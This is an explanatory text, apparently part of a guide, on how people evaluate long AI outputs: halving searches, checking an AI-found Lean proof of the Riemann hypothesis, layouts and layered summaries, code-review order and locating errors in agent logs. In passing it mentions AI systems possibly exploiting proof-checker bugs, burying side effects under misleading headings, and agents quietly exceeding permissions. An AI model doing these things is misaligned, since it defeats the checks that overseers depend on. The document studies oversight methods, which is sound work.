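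Halving cannot find an error in four minutes in most reports, because their claims are largely independent. Checking claim 120 does not show whether the error comes before or after it. The evaluator also does not know whether there is one error, several or none, and so cannot confidently stop early. Halving would take four minutes if the 240 items were successive steps of a calculation with a wrong final result, any error carried through to every later step, and the evaluator could compare any intermediate value with a correct one in half a minute.

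When the conditions for halving hold, a midpoint test can be slow and still be worth making. Eight tests take less time than reading all 240 claims if each test takes under 15 minutes. A reader who stops at the error takes an hour on average, so halving is faster only if each test takes under seven and a half minutes.

### When a program checks every step

Sometimes a program can do the linear search, and the evaluator needs to read only what the output is supposed to establish. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It is a formal proof written in Lean, a programming language made for such proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem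 Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a release of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. At 30 seconds a line, one person would need about 142,000 hours to read it, or 71 years of full-time work. Halving could not have shortened this, because an invalid step in a proof does not make later steps look wrong. Each later step may still follow from what came before.

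Programs examined the entire proof instead. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one proof checker, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The work still grows with the length of the proof, but machines do it quickly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day after the release. People still had to check the statement, the definitions behind it and the checkers themselves.

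#### The statement

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily this goes wrong. It gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the code as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

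A statement can also be sound but weaker than the claim it accompanies. Xena reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that it passed the checker could easily have assumed it did.

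For the Riemann hypothesis there was little to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, identifies two of the 175,187 files as containing the whole claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statements, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The main statement, which takes up a couple of lines, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Every clause needs attention. For example, without the exception for negative even numbers the statement would be false, since the function is zero at −2.

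#### The definitions

The statement is short because it uses the zeta function by name and leaves the definition to Mathlib. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built that definition and describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Mathematically, the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the construction assigns one. Artificial Wasteland recounts that Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, and that two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission would have been harmless, but no one could have known that from the statement alone.

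Experts had reviewed these definitions before the proof existed, so people could verify the result within a day. Other theorems require much more reading. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. At 30 seconds a line, reading them would take about 47 hours, and experts probably need longer for definitions of this kind. When Xena published its post, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

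#### The checkers

Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, can have bugs. Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, which led to a short spike in discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen this happen except where someone had asked for it.

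The community used several checkers written by different programmers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche also comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in the release matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Sutherland found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an unproved assumption hidden in the 17 million lines.

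#### A shorter proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein found that its theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six checkers accepted it. At 30 seconds a line, a person could read it in about 16 working weeks. But the shorter version saves almost no time for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, because they have to read the same lines in either version.

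Even so, the same words may have different meanings in the two releases, which use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions unchanged but some of the lower ones different. He had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

A shorter proof is more useful to someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, which a checker can't show. Mathematicians could be sure of the theorem long before any of them understood the argument. Rubinstein began a guide in ordinary mathematical language, but its second draft, from 22 November, had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

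Few AI outputs are written in a language with rules as exact as Lean's, but programs can still do parts of an ordinary evaluation, such as repeating a calculation or running the tests for a piece of code. In a report of 240 claims, a program might confirm that 90 quotations match their sources word for word. The evaluator would still have to judge whether each quotation supports its claim.

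## Ordering, grouping and summarising an output so that parts can be looked up

A good layout helps most when the evaluator knows which item they want and only has to find it. An AI system can prepare its output for such lookups, but it needs instructions, which the evaluator should settle before the system starts writing:

1. List the questions that the evaluator will bring to the output, such as "How does the design meet requirement 47?" or "What did the agent do on Tuesday?"
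2. Choose a sort key that the evaluator already knows. Requirement numbers, dates, sources and file names all work. An AI system's own ranking by importance doesn't, because the evaluator can't predict where an item will fall in it.
3. Use the same key and headings in every output of that kind, so that evaluators learn where things are.
4. Group items under labels that exclude one another, so that each item has only one possible place.
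5. Add an index for questions that the main order does not serve.
6. List what is missing, such as requirements the system did not address or files it could not open.

The best sort key depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. On GitHub and similar sites, programmers propose changes in a pull request for colleagues to review, and the site lists the changed files alphabetically. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers about this order. Of the 1,069 who rated it, 10.2% called it optimal and 53.9% suboptimal. Defenders liked being able to predict where a file would be. Critics wanted to start with the main logic and follow a change from file to file, and they complained that alphabetical order separated code from its tests.

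Alphabetical order suits someone looking for one file by name, while someone who has to read every file needs an order in which each file helps them understand the next. About two-thirds of the respondents wanted to be able to change the order, which software can easily allow. However, the survey only recorded opinions, and reviewers may still miss errors when the files are in an order they like.

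### A specification with 60 requirements

Suppose a company gives an AI system a specification with 60 numbered requirements for a booking service, and the system answers with a 12,000-word design. An evaluator who reads 240 words a minute needs 50 minutes to read it.

In the first version, the design is continuous prose about architecture, then data, then screens. Under requirement 47, staff must be able to export a customer's records. The passage about this could be under data, privacy or administration. The evaluator can search for "export", but the passage may use the word "download" instead, so finding no match is only weak evidence that the design omits the requirement.

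The second version divides the same text into 60 entries of about 200 words each, in the order of the requirements. The evaluator can find entry 47 in at most six comparisons, and probably fewer, because they can guess that it is about three-quarters of the way down. If the design leaves out requirement 47, entry 48 follows entry 46.

| Question | Prose | Ordered by requirement |
|---|---|---|
| How does the design meet requirement 47? | 25 minutes on average | About a minute |
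| Did the system leave out requirement 47? | 50 minutes if it did | A few seconds |
| Does the design meet all 60 requirements? | 50 minutes, with a checklist at hand | 50 minutes |

The last row hardly changes, because the evaluator still has to read everything. The ordered version only saves them from matching passages to requirements as they read.

Sixty headings in the right order can also make an incomplete design look complete. Entry 47 might contain only a promise that the service "supports the export of records as required". The evaluator can use the heading to find the entry, but has to read the entry to judge whether the design meets the requirement.

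Some passages serve several requirements. If one paragraph about logging in covers requirements 8, 19 and 33, the system should keep it in entry 8 and put a pointer to it in the other two. Copying it into all three entries would lengthen the text, and the copies might later differ.

The system that wrote the design also wrote the list of missing requirements, and it may have overlooked one. A simple program can check that the 57 entries and three listed omissions cover 60 different numbers, but not whether the text under number 47 is about exports.

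Ordering by requirement can also separate passages that conflict. Entry 12 might require the service to delete customer records after 30 days, while entry 47 requires it to give staff a year of them. In the prose version, both requirements might have been in the section on data, where a reader could notice the conflict. An index line such as "customer records: 12, 47" points the reader to both entries, but the index won't help with conflicts between entries it doesn't list together.

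### Groups and labels

Many outputs have no numbers or names that the evaluator knows in advance, but the evaluator can still skip most of the items if they are grouped by subject. In an early test with web search, Chen and Dumais (2000), in *Bringing Order to the Web*, had software sort the results into categories, and people found information 50% faster than in the usual ranked list.

The two displays differed in several ways, so it was unclear what had helped. *Optimizing Search by Showing Results In Context* (Dumais, Cutrell and Chen, 2001) therefore compared seven displays in four experiments with 18 to 20 people each. Every participant did 30 tasks, such as finding a band's home page among 100 results. Average times ranged from 70 to 84 seconds with grouped displays and from 96 to 105 seconds with lists. Grouping seemed to save more time when the answer ranked below the first 20 results.

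Adding a category name to each result in an ungrouped list did not save time; people took 99 seconds with the names and 96 without them. When the results were grouped, people took just over 80 seconds even without the names, so the grouping itself saved time. An AI system that tags every claim in a report as "legal" or "financial" will probably help less than one that puts the legal claims together.

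Category names still have some use. Participants disliked unnamed groups and opened more page summaries when using them, 4.2 per task instead of 2.8. They were fastest with displays that showed both category names and page titles, perhaps because a few examples make clear what a category covers.

The results of these experiments support grouping as an aid to lookup, but they don't show whether people can safely conclude that something is absent, because every task had an answer and participants stopped when they found one.

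Groups can also slow a search down. In one task, people took longer to find the website of Seattle Weekly, a local newspaper, with categories than with a list, probably because they looked under both "Entertainment & Media" and "Society & Politics". This is why group labels should not overlap. If an item is in the wrong group, the evaluator may read all of the right group and wrongly conclude that the output omits it.

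AI systems still misfile items, most often at the upper level of a hierarchy, where errors do the most harm. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents organise scattered information into hierarchies, error rates were higher at the upper level than at the lower one in all three kinds of task. In a task with software design proposals, the agents reconstructed 96% of the lower-level groups, but 596 of 1,250 outputs had errors only at the upper level, such as an intact storage proposal filed under apps. An evaluator who starts at the top and rules out "apps" skips the entire proposal.

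The choice of categories also matters, especially when the system being evaluated chooses them. Suppose an AI system reviews a new drug under the headings "Effectiveness", "Cost" and "Convenience". It might mention nausea under "Convenience" and a rare liver problem in a remark about the cost of blood tests. Every statement could be true and correctly filed, yet nobody looking through the headings would see that the drug has side effects. This can happen unintentionally, since the system may have copied the structure of its sources.

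An evaluator can prevent much of this by fixing the headings before the system writes, including the ones where they expect bad news. They can then quickly see if the section on side effects is empty. The headings should include "Other" for items that fit nowhere else, and a program can check that every item appears exactly once. Dumais and colleagues ordered their categories by the number of matching pages, so the order changed with each search, but suggested that a consistent order might work better.

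### Comparing many outputs

Evaluators sometimes have to judge many answers to the same prompt, for example to choose between two language models. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes layouts built for this purpose that show the full text of every answer. The software compares each pair of sentences and groups those that share many words and appear at about the same point in their answers. It then colours each group, or prints the group's sentences one below another with repeated words in grey.

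Twenty-four students tried these layouts and a plain list. With nine versions of an email, the layout had no measurable effect, since anyone could read all nine in a few minutes. In a second task, the students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 25 from its GPT-4. They listed more differences with the new layouts but also worked longer, 9.7 minutes on average against 8.8. Students who worked longer tended to list more, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. The number of differences listed is also a poor guide to how many were correct.

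One participant stopped reading a sentence when the colours showed that it matched an earlier one. This saves time but is risky when two sentences differ only by the word "not". In a separate case study, a participant working on trademark law instead compared similar sentences closely, because a changed adjective could matter to a case. The method sometimes failed, either finding nothing to colour, as with varied stories and poems, or colouring so much that the groups were hard to see.

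A display that merges the answers can give a better overview but make detailed questions harder to answer. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned a set of answers into a graph in which each answer is a path and shared wording appears only once. They compared the graph with a plain list in three online experiments. When participants judged which of two sets was more varied, their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph. When they answered detailed questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name came up most often, accuracy was about 6 points higher with the list. For questions about differences between the outputs of two prompts, it was 10 points higher with the list.

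*Evalet* (2025) describes a tool that splits outputs into fragments and groups them by evaluation criterion, so that an evaluator can look at everything relevant to tone, for example. *LLMartini* (2025) reports that 18 people worked more efficiently when they could compare and combine answers from several models in one window than when they had to switch between tabs. This is a weaker result than a gain in accuracy would be, because evaluators can also finish sooner by overlooking things.

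### Summaries in layers

A long output can also have a summary of each part, then summaries of those summaries, up to a single one at the top. Suppose it has n passages and each summary covers b parts. An evaluator looking for one passage reads the b summaries below the top, chooses one, reads its b parts and continues down. There are log_b n levels, so this takes:

b log_b n short readings

With 1,000 passages and ten parts per summary, that is 30 readings. Checking all the summaries is a much larger job. There are 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 of them, and each check means reading the summary and its ten parts, which makes 1,221 readings. In general the number is:

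(b + 1)(n − 1)/(b − 1)

In an output of 10,000 passages, finding one takes 40 readings, while the full check takes 12,221. The number of readings needed to find a passage grows with the logarithm of the output's length, while the number needed for the full check grows in proportion to the length.

Choosing b involves the same trade-off as choosing the breadth and depth of a menu, except that each extra level of summary can also lose details. If each summary keeps a given detail 90% of the time, the detail gets through three levels 73% of the time.

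The short path also depends on summaries that show which branch to take. Summaries can usually direct an evaluator to the part of a report about shipping costs. They can't direct the evaluator to a false claim that the summarising system did not notice, because the summary above it will either repeat the claim as fact or leave it out.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI experiment in summarising whole books in layers. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into sections, and a version of the language model GPT-3 shortened each section to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model then summarised these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13 at first, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book.

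Wu and colleagues wanted people to be able to train and judge the model without reading entire books. Trained raters compared each summary only with the text the model had used to write it, which might itself consist of summaries. The researchers estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if it had covered a whole book.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any individual step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

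Checking every step can still miss errors caused by missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". An evaluator who compared the summary with the same passage could easily accept it. Even all 1,221 readings in the earlier example might therefore miss such an error, since each check uses only local text.

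Wu and colleagues point out that summaries built from chapter summaries can also miss a theme. A book may build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book. A summary of an agent log can similarly miss that an agent exceeded its permissions slightly in 50 different places.

The layers do make it easier to trace a statement, because a reader can follow an isolated fact in a summary down the tree to the original text. *TreeReader* (2025) applies this to academic papers and shows the source passage when the reader moves the cursor to the end of a key point. Dumais and colleagues found that people were somewhat faster when page summaries were always visible than when they had to point at a title to see them, though the difference was only borderline significant. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document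 Summary Verification* (2026) describes a layout that arranges source documents around the summary sentences they relate to, which helps when one sentence draws on many documents. Tracing starts from what the summary contains, so it gives an evaluator no starting point for finding what the summary omits.

Omissions were common in later systems too. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) measured factual precision, the share of a summary's facts that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the important facts that the summary includes. On legal documents, plain merging of summaries scored 57.5 for precision and 41.5 for recall. Adding supporting extracts from the source raised these only to 57.8 and 43.7.

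Summaries written before anyone knows the question are especially likely to lack the answer. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), an AI system that had only summaries of conversations got 378 of 1,540 questions wrong, and missing information caused 41.3% of those errors. One summary included the fact that Joanna had recommended a fantasy series to Nate, but not the title of the series. A person with only that summary could not have named the series either. If evaluators list their questions before the system writes the summary, it can keep the details needed to answer them.

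People may not open the details even when they are available. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the records of an AI agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. Summarising the record as a series of steps made it shorter but encouraged people to rely on it too much. The paper recommends an overview from which people can easily reach the detail, though displays of individual steps raise further problems.

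### File order in code review

Errors in separate files are mostly independent, so a code reviewer cannot find them by halving, whatever order the files are in. The order can still affect which errors the reviewer notices.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The researchers put one error in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One error denied some customers a discount. Of the 56 people who saw its file first, 34 found it (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36%). The other error doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. Of those who saw its file first, 52% found it, compared with 43% of those who saw it last, a difference that could be due to chance.

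Fregnan and colleagues describe the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the error. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't, so the figure sounds more dramatic than the drop from 61% to 36%. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them did not think a file's position had affected whether they found the errors, so asking evaluators whether the layout influenced them is a poor way to find out.

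In everyday projects the effect on errors is harder to see. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the changes and for test files. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for consequences in 330,343 pull requests. Among files that programmers later changed again, the share whose next change was a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The effect is very weak and may have other causes, since alphabetical order does not assign files to positions at random. The measure is also crude, because a later bug fix may not concern anything the earlier reviewer could have noticed.

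The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced by about 8.7% the odds that a given file received any comment. At that rate, ten more files reduce the odds by about 60%.

The first question about AI-written code is whether a person reviews it at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same projects. Of the agents' pull requests that received reviews, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.08% only by people. Of the people's pull requests that received reviews, 25.21% were reviewed only by people. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's work. These figures do not measure how much code people read, since some may have read it without commenting.

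When people do take part, AI-written code seems to need more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The code itself may not be the only reason. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), the researchers labelled some segments as AI-generated although people had written all of them. Participants spent more time on the labelled code without examining it more closely, so time on screen is an unreliable sign of careful checking.

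An evaluator who can't read every file with equal care should start with those where an error would do the most harm. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for orders that reviewers already follow on GitHub, including largest change first and most similar to the pull request's description first. Either order may be a reasonable guide, but a one-line change to a password check can matter more than 500 lines of new help text.

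If two people evaluate the same output, one of them can read it in reverse. Two evaluators who read in the same order would both miss the discount error 15% of the time if it were in the first file and 41% of the time if it were in the last. If they read in opposite orders, they would both miss it 25% of the time in either position. These figures assume that each evaluator misses the error at the same rates as Fregnan's participants, and that the two evaluators' misses are independent.

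## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning or an agent log

The steps of a calculation or an agent's task build on one another, unlike the files in a code change, which can be right or wrong independently. An evaluator who knows that the final result is wrong looks for the first step that made it wrong, because later steps may only pass the mistake on. Halving finds that step in a few checks if the evaluator can quickly test the state of the work at any point. Programmers often have such a test, but people who read reasoning or agent logs usually have to create one.

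### Bisection in software

In 1997 Brian Ness and Viet Ngo of the computer maker Cray described bisection, which uses halving to find the change that broke a program. If a test passes on the original program and fails after 1,000 changes, the programmer first runs it on the version saved after change 500. Repeated halving finds the faulty change in about ten tests, whereas testing the versions in order would take about 500 on average.

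According to *BISCEPTER*, bisection needs only an ordered history and a test that a computer can run. Each version is a complete program, so the programmer can test version 500 without reading the changes before it. Git also has commands to save and replay the verdicts, so a user can correct a mistaken verdict without starting again. An evaluator who halves a document by hand can do the same by writing down each verdict and the reason for it.

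An agent log is harder to bisect because it may not contain the state of the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such a log to an execution trace, which programmers use to inspect a program's state while it runs. But the log consists of observations, reasoning and tool calls, so entry 500 may read "updated the customer table" without including the table. The evaluator then has to work out from the earlier entries whether the table was correct at that point.

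### Continuing a solution from its midpoint

A written solution to a mathematical problem has no versions to run either, but researchers at Google DeepMind found a substitute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, needed many solutions with the first error marked, in order to train a model that scores individual steps. Paying experts to mark the errors would have been expensive, so they used this procedure:

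1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and cut it in the middle.
2. Have a language model continue from the first half eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known correct answer.
4. If at least one is correct, look for the error in the second half. If none is, look in the first half.
5. Repeat with the remaining part until it is short enough to count as one step.

In one worked example, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 reach the correct answer, so the first error comes after step 4. Half of the continuations from step 6 reach it, but none from step 7 do, so step 7 is the first wrong step. The search takes three tests to find it.

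Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces. Halving then takes four tests, or 32 continuations, while testing every piece takes 128 continuations. With the same computing budget, their full method produced 15 million labelled examples and the step-by-step method produced 200,000. Halving cuts the number of tests only fourfold here, so it can't explain the 75-fold difference alone. The full method also stores old continuations and reuses them in later searches.

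An evaluator can use the procedure to find where a system's reasoning goes wrong, which helps in repairing the system or judging how serious the fault is. The procedure requires a known answer, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation, so an evaluator can't use it to find out whether a solution is correct.

The model must also solve the problem reasonably often. Suppose the first half is sound, but each continuation from it has only a one-in-four chance of succeeding. The probability that all eight fail is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, and the search then wrongly turns to the first half. If the chance of success is only one in ten, the probability is 43%. To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

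The opposite mistake occurs when a continuation repairs an earlier error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the model reaches the correct answer despite an obvious mistake in step 6. If 5% of continuations make such a repair, at least one of eight will do so 34% of the time, and the search will move past the error. Running 16 continuations instead of eight raises this figure to 56%, while lowering the risk in the earlier example from 10% to 1%.

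Sun and colleagues replaced the rule that one correct answer is enough to count a step as right. They label a step wrong if the model's estimated chance of success after it is at most half its estimated chance from the bare question. They chose this threshold after comparing the estimates with human labels for 1,000 steps. Some of the steps people had labelled wrong still led to a correct answer at least once.

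They also changed where the search begins. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones. Their variant therefore makes its first test a quarter of the way through the solution for hard problems and three quarters of the way through for easy ones. The table shows the work needed to find the first error in 800 wrong solutions. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model produces.

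| Search | Steps tested | Continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Halving | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Halving from the expected position | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The new starting position saved only about 3% of the tests. Most of the other savings came from adjusting the number of continuations to each problem's difficulty. Solutions in the dataset averaged ten steps, so ordinary halving needed only about 3.3 tests per solution, compared with 5.3 for testing the steps in order. A better starting position should help more in longer solutions.

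It is less clear how often either search finds the true first error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mark some correct steps as wrong and some wrong steps as correct, and they leave a full comparison with human labels to later work. The labels were still useful for training. On 500 competition problems, a majority vote among 64 answers from Gemini Pro was correct 67.2% of the time, and weighting the votes with a model trained on the labels raised this to 69.4%.

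This test appeals to evaluators because it requires very little reading. They compare eight final answers with the correct one and don't have to follow the reasoning behind them.

### Asking which half of a log contains the error

Continuing an agent's task is harder than continuing a calculation, because the agent may need the same files and web pages it had before. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether a language model could find the decisive mistake just by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles share a task. A program generated all but one of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and has logs of 5 to 130 steps.

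Three experts marked the earliest step in each log whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or a combined average of about 27 minutes per log. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own first answers. The researchers left out many Magentic-One logs that were too long to annotate, so the average understates how long such work can take.

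Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the step with the mistake. In the second, it judged the steps one at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, the halving method, it chose the upper or lower half of the log as the location of the mistake, received that half and chose again, until one step remained. The table shows how often the model identified the correct step with each method, both when it was given the correct answer to the task and when it wasn't.

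| Method | Short logs, answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Long logs, answer known | Long logs, answer unknown | Tokens, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | – |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

None of these methods was accurate enough to rely on. On short logs without the correct answer, all three did worse than random guessing. The differences on long logs are too small to rank the methods, since each succeeded on between two and five of just under 60 logs. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

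Reading the whole log worked better for less exact questions. It identified the responsible agent in 51% to 55% of cases, more often than the other methods. On long logs it also came within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time, compared with 36% for halving and 34% for the step-by-step method. Zhang and colleagues combined two methods, reading the whole log to pick an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy on long logs to 12.3% but used 149,177 tokens.

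Halving used about twice as many tokens as reading the log once, which matches the calculated total for reading the entire remaining stretch at every step.

Deciding which half of a log contains the mistake takes a lot of work because the reader has to search both halves for it. A programmer who tests version 500, by contrast, gets a result without examining the changes on either side. A reader who finds the mistake no longer needs halving. Otherwise, the reader has to guess, and a wrong guess discards the half with the mistake. Halving a log of 32 steps takes five such answers. If each is right 59% of the time, all five are right 7% of the time, which is about the accuracy that GPT-4o reached on the long logs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get all five right 3% of the time.

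An evaluator should ask about the state of the work at one point, such as "Does the table contain every customer after step 16?" This question works as a midpoint test if the evaluator can see the table and knows how many customers there should be.

Newer models are much better at finding the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for logs from the same dataset. The best model on short logs, which averaged nine steps, named the right step in 52.4% of them. The best on long logs, which averaged 29 steps, did so in 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with 33 of 63 short logs and 11 of 28 long ones, so one more success on a long log would add about 3.6 percentage points. Naming the responsible agent was easier, with a best result of 82.1% on long logs.

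Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contained more information about the error than their answers did. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the classifier picked the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14.3% of the time with any of three prompting methods. The classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where errors usually occur.

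An evaluator can use a model's answer to decide where to look first, but on long logs that answer is still wrong more often than right. *DoVer* (2025) describes an automatic test of such answers. The system changes the suspected step, reruns the task from there and measures whether the agents get further. If the task then succeeds, the evaluator has much better evidence than the model's answer alone. However, one success may be luck, because agents often act differently when they repeat a task.

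### How people find faults in agent logs

Only a few small studies have measured how people do this work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves the state of each agent before every message. Users can return to a message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. Six people experienced with language models had 15 minutes for each of two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that didn't let them go back. With the full tool, they read for about ten minutes on average before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions.

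In one of these runs, the agents had to look up a baseball player's statistics. They reached the right web page but misread its table, received instructions that didn't say to sort it, and finally returned the figures for a more famous player. Several mistakes contributed, so people could reasonably disagree about which step to blame.

Eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. Only two succeeded, so knowing where a run went wrong was often not enough to fix it.

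Hutter and Pradel (2026) found a larger benefit from AgentStepper, a tool that summarises each event in one sentence and saves the code after every tool call, so that users can see what each call changed. Twelve students and doctoral candidates used either AgentStepper or the raw logs, and had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the programs that ran the agents. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with AgentStepper and 2 of 12 with the raw logs.

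One bug kept an agent's edits from reaching the code. The log showed a successful tool call, but the saved code had not changed. Participants answering general questions about another agent's behaviour did only slightly better with the tool (a median score of 67%) than without it (64%). This suggests that the tool helped most when it revealed something the log did not contain.

The sample is very small, however. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for both bugs, but on each one, three of five people succeeded with the tool and one of six without it. If the tool had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in five. Pooling the two bugs reduces that chance to about one in twenty, but counts most participants twice.

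*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, a display that draws an agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding sessions, five with the diagram and five with the agent program's ordinary log. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram, taking 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% correctly with the log, taking 99.7 seconds. This is the clearest gain in the three studies, but the task was much easier than finding an unknown fault in a complete log, because the researchers had already selected the relevant part and participants only had to recognise the right answer.

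An error that the display marks in red may not have caused the failure. In one user's session, VibeTrace marked three errors in a task that should have produced a web page. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to use the file-writing tool. The cause was therefore in the agent's settings, and an evaluator who stopped at the first red mark would have blamed the search limit.

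### Displays of reasoning steps

Layout can also help people check reasoning when they have to read every step. In *ReTrace* (2025), a participant compared a model's raw reasoning to a book without chapters and found a structured display easier to follow. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such displays improve accuracy. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four displays and analysed results from 125 students. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and named the wrong step in any solution they thought was incorrect.

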